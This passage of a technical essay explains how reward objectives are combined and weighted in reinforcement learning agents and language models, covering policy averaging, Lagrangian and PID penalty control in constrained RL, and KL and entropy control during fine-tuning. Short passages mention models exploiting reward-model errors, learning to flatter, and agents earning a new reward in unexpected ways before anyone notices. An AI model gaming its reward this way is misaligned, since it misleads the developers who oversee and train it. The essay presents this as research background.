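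A commenter on *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* objects to blending policies at all, because a driver at a junction may have reasons to turn left and reasons to turn right but doesn't want to steer at an angle in between.

When one policy steers a car left and another steers it right, the result of blending them depends on what the designer averages. Averaging the steering angles sends the car straight ahead. Averaging action values does the same if each policy's values fall with the square of the distance from its preferred angle, because the sum of two such curves peaks in the middle. If the values are instead high near each preferred angle and flat elsewhere, the average has two equal peaks, and the controller picks one of them. But a controller that picks again at every moment may alternate between left and right and make little progress. Hunt and colleagues saw this in a grid of 64 squares,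 where one task rewarded going left, the other rewarded going right, and the averaged policy did not commit to either direction.

The same commenter suggests combining each drive's preferences among whole courses of action, then choosing one at random and sticking with it. A network with memory could do this by settling into a state that maintains the turn until it is complete. Another commenter replies that the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, are thought to do something similar by releasing one motor plan and suppressing those that narrowly lost.

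Todorov's mixture can commit to one goal without an added mechanism because each controller's share depends on the state. He combined controllers that moved a simulated hand to two different targets. As the hand approaches one target, that target's controller gets a larger share, which carries the hand further towards it. When the targets were far enough apart, the hand went to one or the other depending on where it started, and it could change course if pushed. Targets closer together would produce a movement in between.

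Commitment also has drawbacks. If the outer loop changes the weights during a turn, the agent needs a rule for when to abandon the turn. A car should finish the turn if the driver gets slightly hungrier, but not if a child runs into the road. An agent that always commits to one stored policy would also miss the bench in the earlier example.

### Combining tasks with "and", "or" and "not"

Haarnoja and colleagues describe their average as a way to do one task "and" another, such as reaching a target and avoiding an obstacle. Earlier methods, including Todorov's, combine rewards with a smooth maximum, which amounts to doing one task "or" another. Millidge mentions later work that adds "not" and builds a logic of policies.

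Combining ordinary values with simple operations can give wrong results. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch anything blue and to fetch any box, with a reward of 1 for success, and is then asked for a blue box. The designer might take the lower of the two values for each action, so that an action scores well only if it is good for both tasks. If the room on the left holds a blue ball and a red box, going left has a value of 1 for each task, so the combined value is also 1, although the room contains no blue box.

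The agent can avoid this mistake by storing a separate value for ending up with each object. The blue ball then scores 1 for colour and 0 for shape, and the red box scores the reverse. "And" takes the lower value, which is 0 for both objects, "or" takes the higher value, and "not" swaps the ones and zeros. This method suits an outer loop that switches between whole tasks, such as delivering parcels and counting stock, but it doesn't help a loop that adjusts weights, such as raising the weight on food from 0.6 to 0.7.

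### The objective as an input

A designer can also train one policy for many objectives and give it the current one as input. Haarnoja and colleagues did this with their physical arm by adding the target's coordinates to its observations and picking a new random target for each episode. The arm learned almost as fast as with a single fixed target, which took about ten minutes. Its final accuracy varied more because some targets were harder to reach.

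A network can take reward weights as an input in the same way. In each update, the training program picks a set of weights, calculates the reward for a stored step under those weights, and adjusts the value estimate for that step and set of weights. It can reuse each stored step with any number of weight sets if it has kept the reward components separate. The network learns what the agent would do later under the same weights, so a perfectly trained network would give the right answer both at the fork and in the room with two shelves.

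In practice, one network has to represent many behaviours. Hunt and colleagues trained such a network on the same experience as their other methods. It found the shared reward when controlling the moving point and the five-jointed arm, but it did not learn a good policy for the ant, where generalised policy improvement and the corrected average almost always succeeded. It also did slightly worse than both on a task with incompatible goals. This is a single comparison using neural networks from 2018, so it is weak evidence of how well a much larger network would do.

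An outer loop can easily push the weights outside the range the policy was trained on. Suppose a designer trains the warehouse robot with penalties from 0 to 3, and its batteries keep dying because of a manufacturing fault. A loop that keeps raising the penalty will reach 10, a value the network was never trained on. The loop then has the least control over the robot when the problem is worst. A designer can cap the penalty at 3, but should treat a weight stuck at its cap as a sign that the loop has failed.

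### Agents that accept a new reward after training

Both goals and weights limit an agent to the kinds of objective the designer had in mind. A forward-backward representation is meant to accept any reward function after training. The agent first learns about its environment without a reward, and learns a whole family of policies, each identified by a list of numbers z (unrelated to Todorov's z). It learns two functions whose product predicts where each policy leads:

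expected visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′)

The agent counts these visits from state s after taking action a and then following policy z, with later visits discounted. It measures them relative to how often s′ appears in its training data. Policy z always picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. When somebody supplies a new reward r, the program takes a sample of states from the data and calculates

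z = average of r(s′) B(s′)

Multiplying this by F gives the average of the reward times the predicted visits, which is the value of the action. The chosen policy takes the action with the highest value under that same policy, so it is optimal if the predictions are exact. Unlike those of an ordinary successor representation, these predictions describe the behaviour that suits the new reward. At the fork, they would predict that the agent takes whichever of water or salt has the higher weight.

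Exact predictions would generally require very long lists of numbers. With shorter lists, the agent loses some distinctions. For example, if B is the same for water and salt, swapping their weights leaves z unchanged, so the agent's behavior doesn't change. The agent also can't learn about places missing from its data, so a robot with no experience of stairs would not climb them however large the reward.

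Researchers call a large policy trained to accept many objectives in this way a behaviour foundation model. Its main advantage for an outer loop is that changing the objective takes only one calculation. The designer still has to write a reward that matches the intended goal. The agent may immediately start earning that reward in an unexpected way, with no training period in which somebody might notice.

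### Language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model to earn a high reward while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. If each whole reply y counts as one action, the best policy has the form

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a developer trains one model for helpfulness and another for brevity from the same reference. Giving their log-probabilities weights of 1 − w and w, adding them and normalising the result produces exactly the best policy for a reward mixed in those proportions. This is another case in which averaging is exact because there is only one decision.

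Running two models for every reply takes twice the computation. A cheaper alternative is to interpolate the models' parameters:

θ = (1 − w)θ_A + wθ_B

If fine-tuning changed the parameters only slightly, the scores that determine the next word change almost in proportion to the change in parameters. The interpolated model then behaves approximately like the weighted combination, and the developer can adjust w between replies. The approximation may fail if the two models have moved far apart, and there is little reason to expect it to work if they started from different reference models.

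In either case the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the problem of the two shelves occurs again. Both models can give a high probability to an opening that could lead to either a very helpful long answer or a very brief useless one, even though no single continuation is likely under both. Averaging next-token probabilities doesn't account for this.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and adjust which of its replies reach the user. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score each reply by its helpfulness minus λ times its harmfulness. They choose λ before deployment, using a small set of prompts and several sampled replies to each. If replies follow the model's distribution reweighted by this score, average harm falls as λ rises, so a simple search finds the value at which harm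 just meets a chosen limit.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a risky reply, with helpfulness 2 and harm 1, or a safe one, with helpfulness 1 and harm 0. With β = 1 and λ = 0, the reweighted model gives the risky reply 73% of the time. To reduce average harm to 0.2, λ must rise to 2.39.

The method works best with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several replies and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Chittepu and colleagues say that λ has an exact interpretation here, but picking the top reply differs from sampling from the reweighted distribution. In the example, with λ at 2.39 and four replies, the program returns a risky reply only when all four are risky, which happens 6% of the time. With λ just under 1, it would return a risky reply 94% of the time. Differences between prompts smooth out such jumps, and in the researchers' tests average harm met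 the limit at the calibrated λ.

The tests covered two models with about 3 billion parameters each. For the Llama model, the resulting λ was 0.6. Separate reward and cost models scored the responses to 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-N with this λ balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that left the model unchanged. It was more helpful than one fine-tuned model and about as harmless. Safe RLHF, which trains the model under a limit on harm, did better still.

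When GPT-4o-mini judged the replies instead, changing λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2.0 made almost no difference. Chittepu and colleagues point out that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models, so it may simply have rated overall quality. Alternatively, selection may have improved the scores without making much difference that a reader would notice. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

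When the separate models scored the replies, methods that apply the score to each token gave less helpful replies than the unaligned starting model. The strongest of these methods uses a network that predicts the final score from a partial reply, much like a value function. For all these methods, λ is only a rule of thumb, because the exact calculation would have to cover every possible continuation.

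The calibrated λ also depends on the prompts. If users ask more dangerous questions than those in the calibration set, average harm can exceed the limit while λ stays at 0.6. Chittepu and colleagues suggest choosing a cautiously high λ, but they have not analysed how well this works. The published method measures harm once and then stops. An outer loop could adjust λ, but the method does not include one.

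### Comparing the designs

| Design | Training | Objectives within reach | Outside that range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todorov's mixtures | One solution for each set of final rewards | Weighted sums of exponentiated final rewards | Needs a new solution |
| Averaged action values | One agent for each component | Mixtures of tasks that don't conflict | Overrates actions that lead to conflicts |
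| Goal or weights as input | One longer run covering many objectives | Objectives like those in training | Unpredictable |
| Forward-backward representation | One long run on varied data, without a reward | Any reward the representation can distinguish | Ignores distinctions it can't represent |
| Interpolated parameters | One fine-tuned model for each component | Mixtures of models that stay close together | No guarantee |
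| Choosing among replies | A scoring model for each component | Any weighting of the scores | Can't improve on the replies it samples |

When the designer knows which few weights may change and over what range, giving the policy those weights as an input is the most direct choice. In principle, such a policy handles later decisions correctly, and the designer can test it across the whole range before deployment. Averaging makes more sense when agents for the separate tasks already exist and their goals are compatible, as in the example with the Lego blocks and the obstacle.

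An agent can't get the right behavior for a negative weight, like the one on salt before the rats became deficient, by reversing the sign of action values it learned while seeking salt. Those values are high wherever salt is easy to reach, so after the reversal the agent would avoid a corridor that leads to both salt and food, even though it could walk past the salt. A policy that takes the weight as an input can learn to walk past the salt, as long as its training included negative weights.

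Choosing among replies takes the least work to set up but adds computation to every answer. It is also the easiest to reverse, since setting λ back to its old value restores the old behaviour exactly. How far it can change behaviour depends on the underlying model. If only one reply in a thousand is safe, a program that samples 16 will find a safe one less than 2% of the time, no matter how high the outer loop sets λ.

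## Choosing and tuning the rule that sets the weights

Once an agent can respond to a new reward weight, the outer loop needs a rule for choosing the weight. Most of what researchers know about such rules comes from constrained reinforcement learning, in which the designer sets a limit on some unwanted quantity and the loop sets the penalty for it.

### A limit instead of a weight

In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward and a separate cost at each step. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Write J(π) for the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) for its expected total cost, both with a discount on later steps. The problem is to

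maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. Researchers call an environment with such costs and limits a constrained Markov decision process. A limit of 25 contacts per episode means the same thing in every task, but the penalty that achieves it does not. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 25 fixed penalties, from 0.1 to 10, on each of eight simulated tasks. The right penalty varied widely between tasks and depended on the limit.

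To find the penalty automatically, combine the reward and the limit into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The agent changes its policy to raise L, while the outer loop changes the penalty weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, to lower L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step down this slope is

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C − d))

where K_I sets the size of the step. The weight rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes the multiplier as a learned price for breaking the limit.

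Even the ideal fixed penalty may not be enough on its own. If the warehouse robot is allowed one dead battery in every twenty steps, its best policy is to work on a low battery 19% of the time and recharge otherwise. No fixed penalty makes this policy better than all others. At a penalty of 1.53, where the best choice switches, every mix of working and recharging is equally good, and at any other penalty the robot should always make the same choice. A policy that chooses at random and changes gradually can stay near the right mix if a feedback loop keeps correcting it. Fixed penalties also missed the target in larger tasks. In one, the penalty that Spoor and colleagues selected for a limit of 25 gave an average cost of 4.75.

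### Why the usual update overshoots

If λ starts at zero and never hits its floor, it equals K_I times the sum of the errors so far. Control engineers call this integral control. Its weakness is that the sum keeps growing as long as the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. The penalty is therefore highest just as the cost gets back to the limit, and pushes the cost well below it.

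A simple model shows the resulting oscillation. Suppose that learning to earn reward pushes the cost c up at a constant rate b, while the penalty pushes it down at rate λ. With a dash for a rate of change, this gives

c′ = b − λ

λ′ = K_I(c − d)

Differentiating the first line and substituting the second gives

c″ = −K_I(c − d)

This is the equation of a mass on a spring without friction, so the cost swings around the limit forever. A penalty of b would hold the cost steady. But if the penalty is zero when the cost first reaches the limit, the penalty climbs to 2b, falls back to zero and repeats, a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

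Real learning may have some friction. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which friction comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. The swings die out if this curvature is positive in every direction. The simple model has no curvature, so it has no friction.

### Adding the present error and its rate of change

The rule that Stooke and colleagues proposed adds two terms to the accumulated error. In each iteration, the program does the following:

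1. It runs the current policy and measures the average cost of an episode, J_C.
2. It calculates the error, Δ = J_C − d.
3. It calculates the increase since the last measurement, ∂ = max(0, J_C − J_prev).
4. It updates the accumulated error, I ← max(0, I + Δ).
5. It sets the penalty weight, λ ← max(0, K_PΔ + K_I I + K_D∂).
6. It improves the policy along (∇J − λ∇J_C)/(1 + λ), updates the value estimates and stores J_C as J_prev.

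The three gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. Suppose the limit is 25, the last cost was 30, and the gains are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. If the next four costs are 40, 35, 22 and 27, the rule gives these weights:

| Cost | Error | Accumulated error | Increase | PID weight | Integral term alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 2.65 | 0.15 |
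| 35 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 22 | −3 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 27 | 2 | 24 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

The first weight is 0.1 × 15 + 0.01 × 15 + 0.1 × 10. By the second measurement the cost is falling, so the PID weight drops by half while the integral term is still rising. At a cost of 22, the three terms add up to −0.08, which the floor raises to zero. The last cost is only 2 over the limit, but more than half of the weight comes from the jump of 5 in cost.

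The published algorithm sets the previous cost to zero at the start. In this example, the first increase would then be 40 instead of 10, and the first weight would be 5.65. A program can avoid this jump by taking one measurement before it turns on the derivative term.

In the spring model, the PID rule without its floors gives

(1 + K_D)c″ + K_P c′ + K_I(c − d) = 0

The proportional term now damps the swings. With the gains from the example, each swing is about 18% as large as the one before. Stooke and colleagues derive the general case, where the proportional term adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to the damping matrix and g is the cost minus the limit. The added term has no negative eigenvalues, so it can't reduce the damping in any direction.

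The derivative term acts like extra mass. With K_D at 1 and no proportional term, the cost approaches the limit at half the speed and its first overshoot is 29% smaller, but the oscillations never die out. Stooke and colleagues say that derivative control acts predictively but may be prone to instability. Their rule ignores decreases in cost, so the derivative term never resists a return to safety.

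The integral term is still necessary because the proportional term produces a penalty only while the cost is above the limit. If holding the cost steady takes a penalty of 2, proportional control alone with a gain of 0.1 leaves the cost permanently 20 above the limit.

The damping argument explains what each term does, but it doesn't prove that a learning agent will settle. In *SPPID*, Centorrino, Hoteit and colleagues (2026) call the 2020 rule heuristic. They prove that a related family of PID rules converges when the optimisation problem is convex, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Their proof also doesn't cover a derivative term on a cost limit, because they use that term only for constraints that must hold exactly and use just the proportional and integral terms for upper limits.

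### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested their rule in Safety Gym, where simulated robots cross an arena to reach goals. The robots range from a point to Doggo, which has four legs and twelve joints. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the current one. Hazards appear at random, often on the way to the goal, and touching one adds to the cost. The cost limit per episode was 25 for the point robot, 50 for a car, and 50 or 200 for Doggo, depending on the task.

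The researchers varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude, with proportional gains of 0, 0.25 and 1, and averaged four runs for each setting. They measured safety during training by adding up the violations:

total violation = Σₖ max(0, Dₖ − d)

Here Dₖ is the average undiscounted cost of an episode at iteration k. The four costs in the worked example give 15 + 10 + 0 + 2, or 27. Safe iterations don't offset unsafe ones, so a run whose cost swings evenly around the limit scores badly.

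With integral control alone, the cost overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term reduced total violation in all four tasks for every integral gain below about 0.1, and it damped most of the oscillation in the Doggo goal task for gains above 0.0001. The agents still earned high returns over most of this range. A designer could therefore choose the integral gain less carefully.

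A very high integral gain also stopped the oscillation, but it lowered returns. In the scaled update of step 6, the cost's share of the objective is λ/(1 + λ). In the units of the worked example, with a gain of 0.1, an error of 15 raises λ from 0 to 1.5 in a single iteration, which raises this share from zero to 60%. Stooke and colleagues compared integral gains of 0.1 and 0.001 on one Doggo task. At 0.1, the share kept jumping between its extremes, so in many iterations the agent learned almost nothing about earning reward. With the lower gain and a proportional term, the weight stayed fairly steady and the agent could learn to earn reward in every iteration.

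In another test, the researchers raised the limit during training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. The derivative term made the cost rise more gradually towards the new limit and reduced the overshoot. This result is relevant to designs in which an outer loop moves a set point while the agent learns, because each move creates a sudden error.

### What later comparisons found

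*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared integral control, PID control and a newer rule, each combined with four learning algorithms on two tasks. PID control broke the limit less often than integral control in seven of the eight combinations, though often only slightly. With PPO, the algorithm Stooke and colleagues had used, switching from integral to PID control reduced the violation rate from 68% to 62% on one task and from 81% to 72% on the other.

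Training with the newer rule exceeded the cost limit least often in all eight combinations, with rates of 42% and 47% for PPO. The rule uses active disturbance rejection control, which estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the penalty and compensates for it. It also starts with a loose target and tightens it gradually. For example, if training starts at a steady cost of 60 with a limit of 25 and a tightening speed of 0.1, the target is about 51 after ten units of time and 26 after fifty.

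Zhang and colleagues present PID control as a special case of their method, but their final equation is a PID rule applied to the distance from the moving target, with a correction for the target's acceleration. The improvement over ordinary PID control must therefore come from the moving target and the way the program sets the gains. In one PPO test, the violation rate was 33% with the moving target, 65% with the target fixed at the limit, and 79% with ordinary PID control. Adding a gradually tightening limit to an existing PID loop might give a designer much of the benefit.

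The new method still needs tuning. Changing one of its gains from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%. Results also varied a lot between runs. The violation rate for one baseline on one task was 64% in the main comparison and 87% in a test of settings.

Spoor and colleagues report less favourable results for PID control. They compared a fixed penalty, the ordinary update and PID control on eight tasks, with two limits for each task and ten runs per setting. No rule was consistently best, and changing only the limit could change which rule was best. In an earlier version covering four tasks, the ordinary update matched the best fixed penalty on two and outperformed it on the other two. The researchers attribute this to the different path that learning takes when the penalty changes during training.

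The newer study's gains make it a weak test of the 2020 proposal. Its proportional and integral gains are both 0.0001 and its derivative gain is zero, which it describes as the most common configuration in practice. After ten updates with the same error, the integral term is ten times the proportional one. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains hundreds of times larger than a typical integral gain. In the spring model, the newer study's gains would leave each swing 98% as large as the one before, so the proportional term had little chance to help. The study does show that the label PID is little help in predicting how a rule will behave.

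Tuning is harder with several limits at once. *LOCU* (2026) tests PID control with gains similar to those in the 2020 study, but with constraints that all affect the same policy. Only a narrow range of settings, such as an integral gain of 0.001, kept the costs fairly steady near their limits. Reducing one cost may increase another, so the controllers disturb one another. A homeostatic agent with several needs would probably face the same difficulty, so gains tuned one need at a time may not work together.

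### What to measure and how much to smooth it

A controller holds its measurement at the limit even if the measurement is wrong. If a learned estimate of cost is 5 too low, a loop with a limit of 25 will settle at a true cost of 30 and show no error. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds a correction to the estimated cost before it enters the PID rule. When episodes are short, measuring their actual cost avoids the problem. Stooke and colleagues fed the controller the undiscounted cost of completed episodes.

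Measured costs are noisy because each iteration covers only a few episodes. A common remedy is a moving average that keeps most of its old value and adds a small share of the new measurement. Stooke and colleagues kept 95% of the old value for the proportional term. This cuts the noise's standard deviation to 16% of the original if the noise is independent between iterations, but the average lags the true cost by about 19 iterations. For the derivative term, they kept 90% and compared costs 15 iterations apart. A steady trend changes the cost 15 times as much over that interval as over one iteration, while the noise in the difference is no larger.

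The derivative term can also turn noise into a permanent penalty because it counts increases and ignores decreases. Suppose the true cost is constant and the program uses unsmoothed measurements with a standard deviation of 10. With a derivative gain of 0.1, random increases add 0.56 to the weight on average. The integral term can fall to compensate, but once it reaches zero, the agent is more cautious than the limit requires.

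### How fast the loop can move

Borkar's 2005 convergence result, as described by Spoor and colleagues, requires both the value estimates and the policy to settle on a faster time scale than the multiplier does.

A designer can estimate how fast the rule can safely change the weight by raising the weight once and measuring how much the cost changes and how long the change takes to appear. Suppose raising the weight by 1 lowers the cost by 10, and the effect appears ten updates later. An integral rule then settles only if its gain is below about 0.015. For the cost to approach its limit without oscillating, the gain must be below about 0.0035. Doubling the delay roughly halves both figures. These figures assume the cost responds the same way at every weight, so a cautious designer would start well below them.

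*Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a high starting weight or learning rate can leave the agent with little reward, while low values can let it break the limit.

The choice of optimiser may also change the gain's effect. In its experiments, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. The first step then depends only on the sign of the error. With a learning rate of 0.035, that step raises the weight by 0.035 whether the cost is 1 or 100 over the limit. The weight is no longer proportional to the accumulated error, so a gain tuned for the plain update can't be reused with Adam.

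### Separate values and steady step sizes

Earlier methods trained one value function on the reward with the penalty already included, so a new weight made its estimates out of date. Stooke and colleagues train one value function for reward and another for cost and combine them only when they update the policy:

advantage = A_R − λA_C

The two advantages measure how much better or worse than usual an action is, one for reward and one for cost. This is the reward-bases idea with two components, so a new weight takes effect in the next policy update.

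Dividing the update by 1 + λ limits its size. If λ is 9, the undivided update adds nine times the cost gradient to the reward gradient, which could change the policy too much in one step. The division scales the weights to 10% for reward and 90% for cost.

A second kind of rescaling makes the gains easier to reuse. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same but the right penalty is ten times larger, so all the gains have to be ten times larger as well. Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by

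β = ‖∇J‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

so that reward and cost have equal influence when the weight is 1. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, learning was nearly identical in all three cases. Without the factor it differed greatly.

### Limits on the accumulated error

An accumulated error can grow so large that it takes a long time to undo, a problem known as windup. If the cost stays at 10 for a hundred updates under a limit of 25, an unrestricted sum of errors reaches −1,500. If the cost then rose to 40, the sum would take another hundred updates to return to zero. The rule of Stooke and colleagues avoids this by never letting the sum fall below zero. Centorrino and colleagues instead make the stored value decay towards zero while the weight is at its floor.

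The same thing can happen at the weight's upper cap. Suppose the cap is 1 and the integral gain is 0.01, so a sum of 100 reaches the cap. A cost of 40 for a hundred updates brings the sum to 1,500. If the cost then drops to 20, the weight stays at its cap for another 280 updates. *BCPPO* (2026) prevents this by freezing the sum whenever the next error would push the weight further past its cap. With that rule, the weight starts falling at the first safe measurement.

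The cap on the weight can be set by experiment. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents whose penalty weight continues to change after deployment. The researchers tried fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on some of the training tasks. They set the cap at the last weight before the average return fell to 75% or less of its value without a penalty. This gave caps of 1, 10 or 30, depending on the environment. In use, the average weight peaked at between 25% and 46% of the cap and then declined slowly, so the loop could still have raised the weight in response to a larger error.

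### Reading the curves

Plotting the cost and the weight against time helps to tell the common failures apart.

| Problem | Cost | Weight | First thing to try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Jumps around the limit with no regular period | Jumps with it | Average more episodes, smooth more, lower K_D |
| Delay | Swings regularly around the limit | Swings with the same period and peaks later | Lower K_I or raise K_P |
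| Unattainable limit | Levels off above the limit | Keeps rising or sits at its cap | Loosen the limit |
| Reversed effect | Rises as the weight rises | Keeps rising or sits at its cap | Stop the loop and lower the weight |

Smoothing the cost reduces noise but adds delay, and too much delay causes regular swings. A designer who sees these swings after lengthening the average should shorten it before changing the gains.

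*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how an unattainable limit can ruin training. The researchers required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The weight kept rising, the errors in the value estimates grew out of control, and performance collapsed. Normalising the weights to keep them bounded kept learning stable. With the division by 1 + λ, a large weight would do less severe harm, but at a weight of 99 reward would count for only 1% of the objective and the agent would practically stop learning its task.

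A limit may also be attainable, but only with policies that are hard to find. For this case, the same work adds a requirement that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes. The weight on this requirement rises while the agent is failing to meet it, which encourages the agent to pass through policies that break the other limits on the way to better ones.

A reversed effect, like that of the off-road penalty in the racing study, is the most dangerous failure because feedback makes it worse. When costs are noisy, it can be hard to tell apart from an unattainable limit. Measuring the cost at several fixed weights distinguishes the two, and the trials used to set the cap can provide these measurements.

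### What a limit on the average allows

The integral rule itself guarantees something about average cost. Every update raises the weight by at least K_I times the error, since the floor at zero can only add to it. If the weight starts at zero and equals λ_N after N updates, then

average error ≤ λ_N / (K_I N)

With a gain of 0.01 and a weight of 2 after 1,000 updates, the cost was at most 0.2 over the limit on average. This guarantee is useful only if the weight stays bounded. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) assumes for its analysis that costs are bounded and that some policy meets every limit by a margin, so the analysis does not cover limits that no policy can meet. The analysis also divides the step size by the square root of the number of episodes.

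An average over training lets safe policies make up for dangerous ones. With a limit of 25, half the iterations could have a cost of 50 and the other half zero. A proof that the final policy meets the limit is stronger, but it still covers only the expected cost. A policy that causes no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth also meets a limit of 25.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an example with agents that control simulated machines and choose how long to wait before the next action. One method raises a penalty when a check predicts that an action will break a safety rule. On a pendulum, the best saved versions of these agents broke the rule 8% of the time. The final versions broke it 43% of the time, with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points between runs, so some runs must have ended far worse than others. On a simulated quadrotor, the rate rose from 35% to 59%. On the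 task of balancing a pole on a cart, many final episodes ended early, but the average constraint signal did not reflect this.

A designer who needs to control the cost of each episode can show the agent how much of its cost limit is left. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated power-grid tasks, includes a method called Sauté PPO that subtracts the costs so far from the limit and adds the result to the agent's observations. The agent can then take fewer risks late in an episode that has already incurred high costs, an adjustment that a single penalty weight for all episodes can't produce.

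Where even one violation is unacceptable, the system has to block any action that would cause one. The alternative method in *Learning When to Act* uses a check to predict which actions will break the rule and replaces them, and it had no violations. On the pendulum, it also waited longer between actions than the agent with the penalty, averaging 0.385 seconds compared with 0.304. The method only works if the check can recognise a dangerous action in advance. Designers have such a check for a pendulum, but not for most of the tasks they would give a learning agent.

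## Feedback loops in the training of language models

Developers fine-tune language models with control rules closely related to those that researchers tested on simulated robots. The language model is the policy, choosing the next token is an action, and a whole reply is an episode. A program scores each reply, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

In mathematics, the program can check the reply against a known answer. For most other requests nobody can write such a checker, so developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice from a score R for each reply:

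P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of comparisons. This prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. A score of 5 therefore has meaning only within the reward model that gave it.

During this training, developers may try to hold several quantities near target values. One is the model's distance from its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Another is the randomness of the model's output, because a model that always writes the same reply can't discover a better one. Developers who combine several rewards may also set a target for each, because beyond some point higher-scoring replies are worse.

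### Distance from the starting model

The usual measure of distance between the model in training, π, and the starting model, π₀, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over replies from π. At a KL divergence of 6, a typical reply is about 400 times as probable under the model in training as under the starting model. The program subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward.

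The right β depends on the scale of the reward model, which is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore chose a target distance and let a feedback rule find β:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β (1 + 0.1e)

With a KL of 9 and a target of 6, the relative error is 0.5, which the rule caps at 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1.02, so a β of 0.2 becomes 0.204. A KL of 60 would produce the same 2% increase. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, which protects training from a single bad measurement but slows the response if the model suddenly starts to drift.

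Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller. However, each update multiplies the old β, so the logarithm of β adds up past errors. In the terms used for penalty weights, this is integral control, which can overshoot.

Published training methods now treat the distance in different ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2026 textbook, still includes a KL penalty in its account of training against a reward model. A 2025 comparison of methods against over-optimisation, described below, used fixed values of β. An entropy-control method from the same year set β to zero because it trained on mathematics problems with a checker and had no reward model to over-optimise. These examples show that the adaptive rule isn't universal, but they are too few to show how common it still is.

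Even perfect control of the KL divergence limits only how far the model moves, not in which direction. A model can reach a KL of 6 by learning to explain things more clearly or by learning to flatter. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the KL penalty alone has not been enough to stop models from exploiting errors in their reward.

### Keeping the output random enough

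Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is the average of −log π over the tokens the model writes. If the model always chose between two tokens with probabilities of 98% and 2%, its entropy would be about 0.1. Rewarding the likelier token until its probability reached 99% would lower the entropy to 0.06.

Low entropy can stop learning. A common algorithm, GRPO, writes several replies to each problem and scores each one against the group's average. If two of eight replies are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight replies are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

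Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *EntroPIC*, apply proportional-integral control to this problem. After each step t the program compares the entropy H with its target and calculates

αₜ = K_P (Hₜ − H_target) + K_I Σₖ₍ₖ₌₁…ₜ₋₁₎ (Hₖ − H_target)

The coefficient α changes the weight of some tokens in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Tokens from replies with a positive advantage get a weight of 1 + α, and tokens from replies with a negative advantage get 1 − α. When entropy is too low, α is negative, so the model learns less from its successes and more from its failures. Under the researchers' assumptions, learning from successes lowers entropy on average and learning from failures raises it. (An appendix gives the sign of α the other way round, but the published code agrees with the formula.)

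The program applies these weights only to tokens whose probability is above 95%. Yang and colleagues also tried adjusting all tokens, or all those above 50%, but training was steadiest with the 95% threshold. The loop changes how much the model learns from each result, while the reward stays the same.

If the entropy is 0.06 and the target is 0.1, the current error is −0.04. If the earlier errors add up to −2, the published gains of 1 and 0.01 give an α of −0.04 − 0.02, or −0.06. High-probability tokens then count for 0.94 times their normal weight in good replies and 1.06 times in bad ones.

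The stability argument treats the effect of α on entropy as linear. If eₖ is the error after step k and C is a positive constant, proportional control gives

eₖ₊₁ = (1 − C K_P) eₖ

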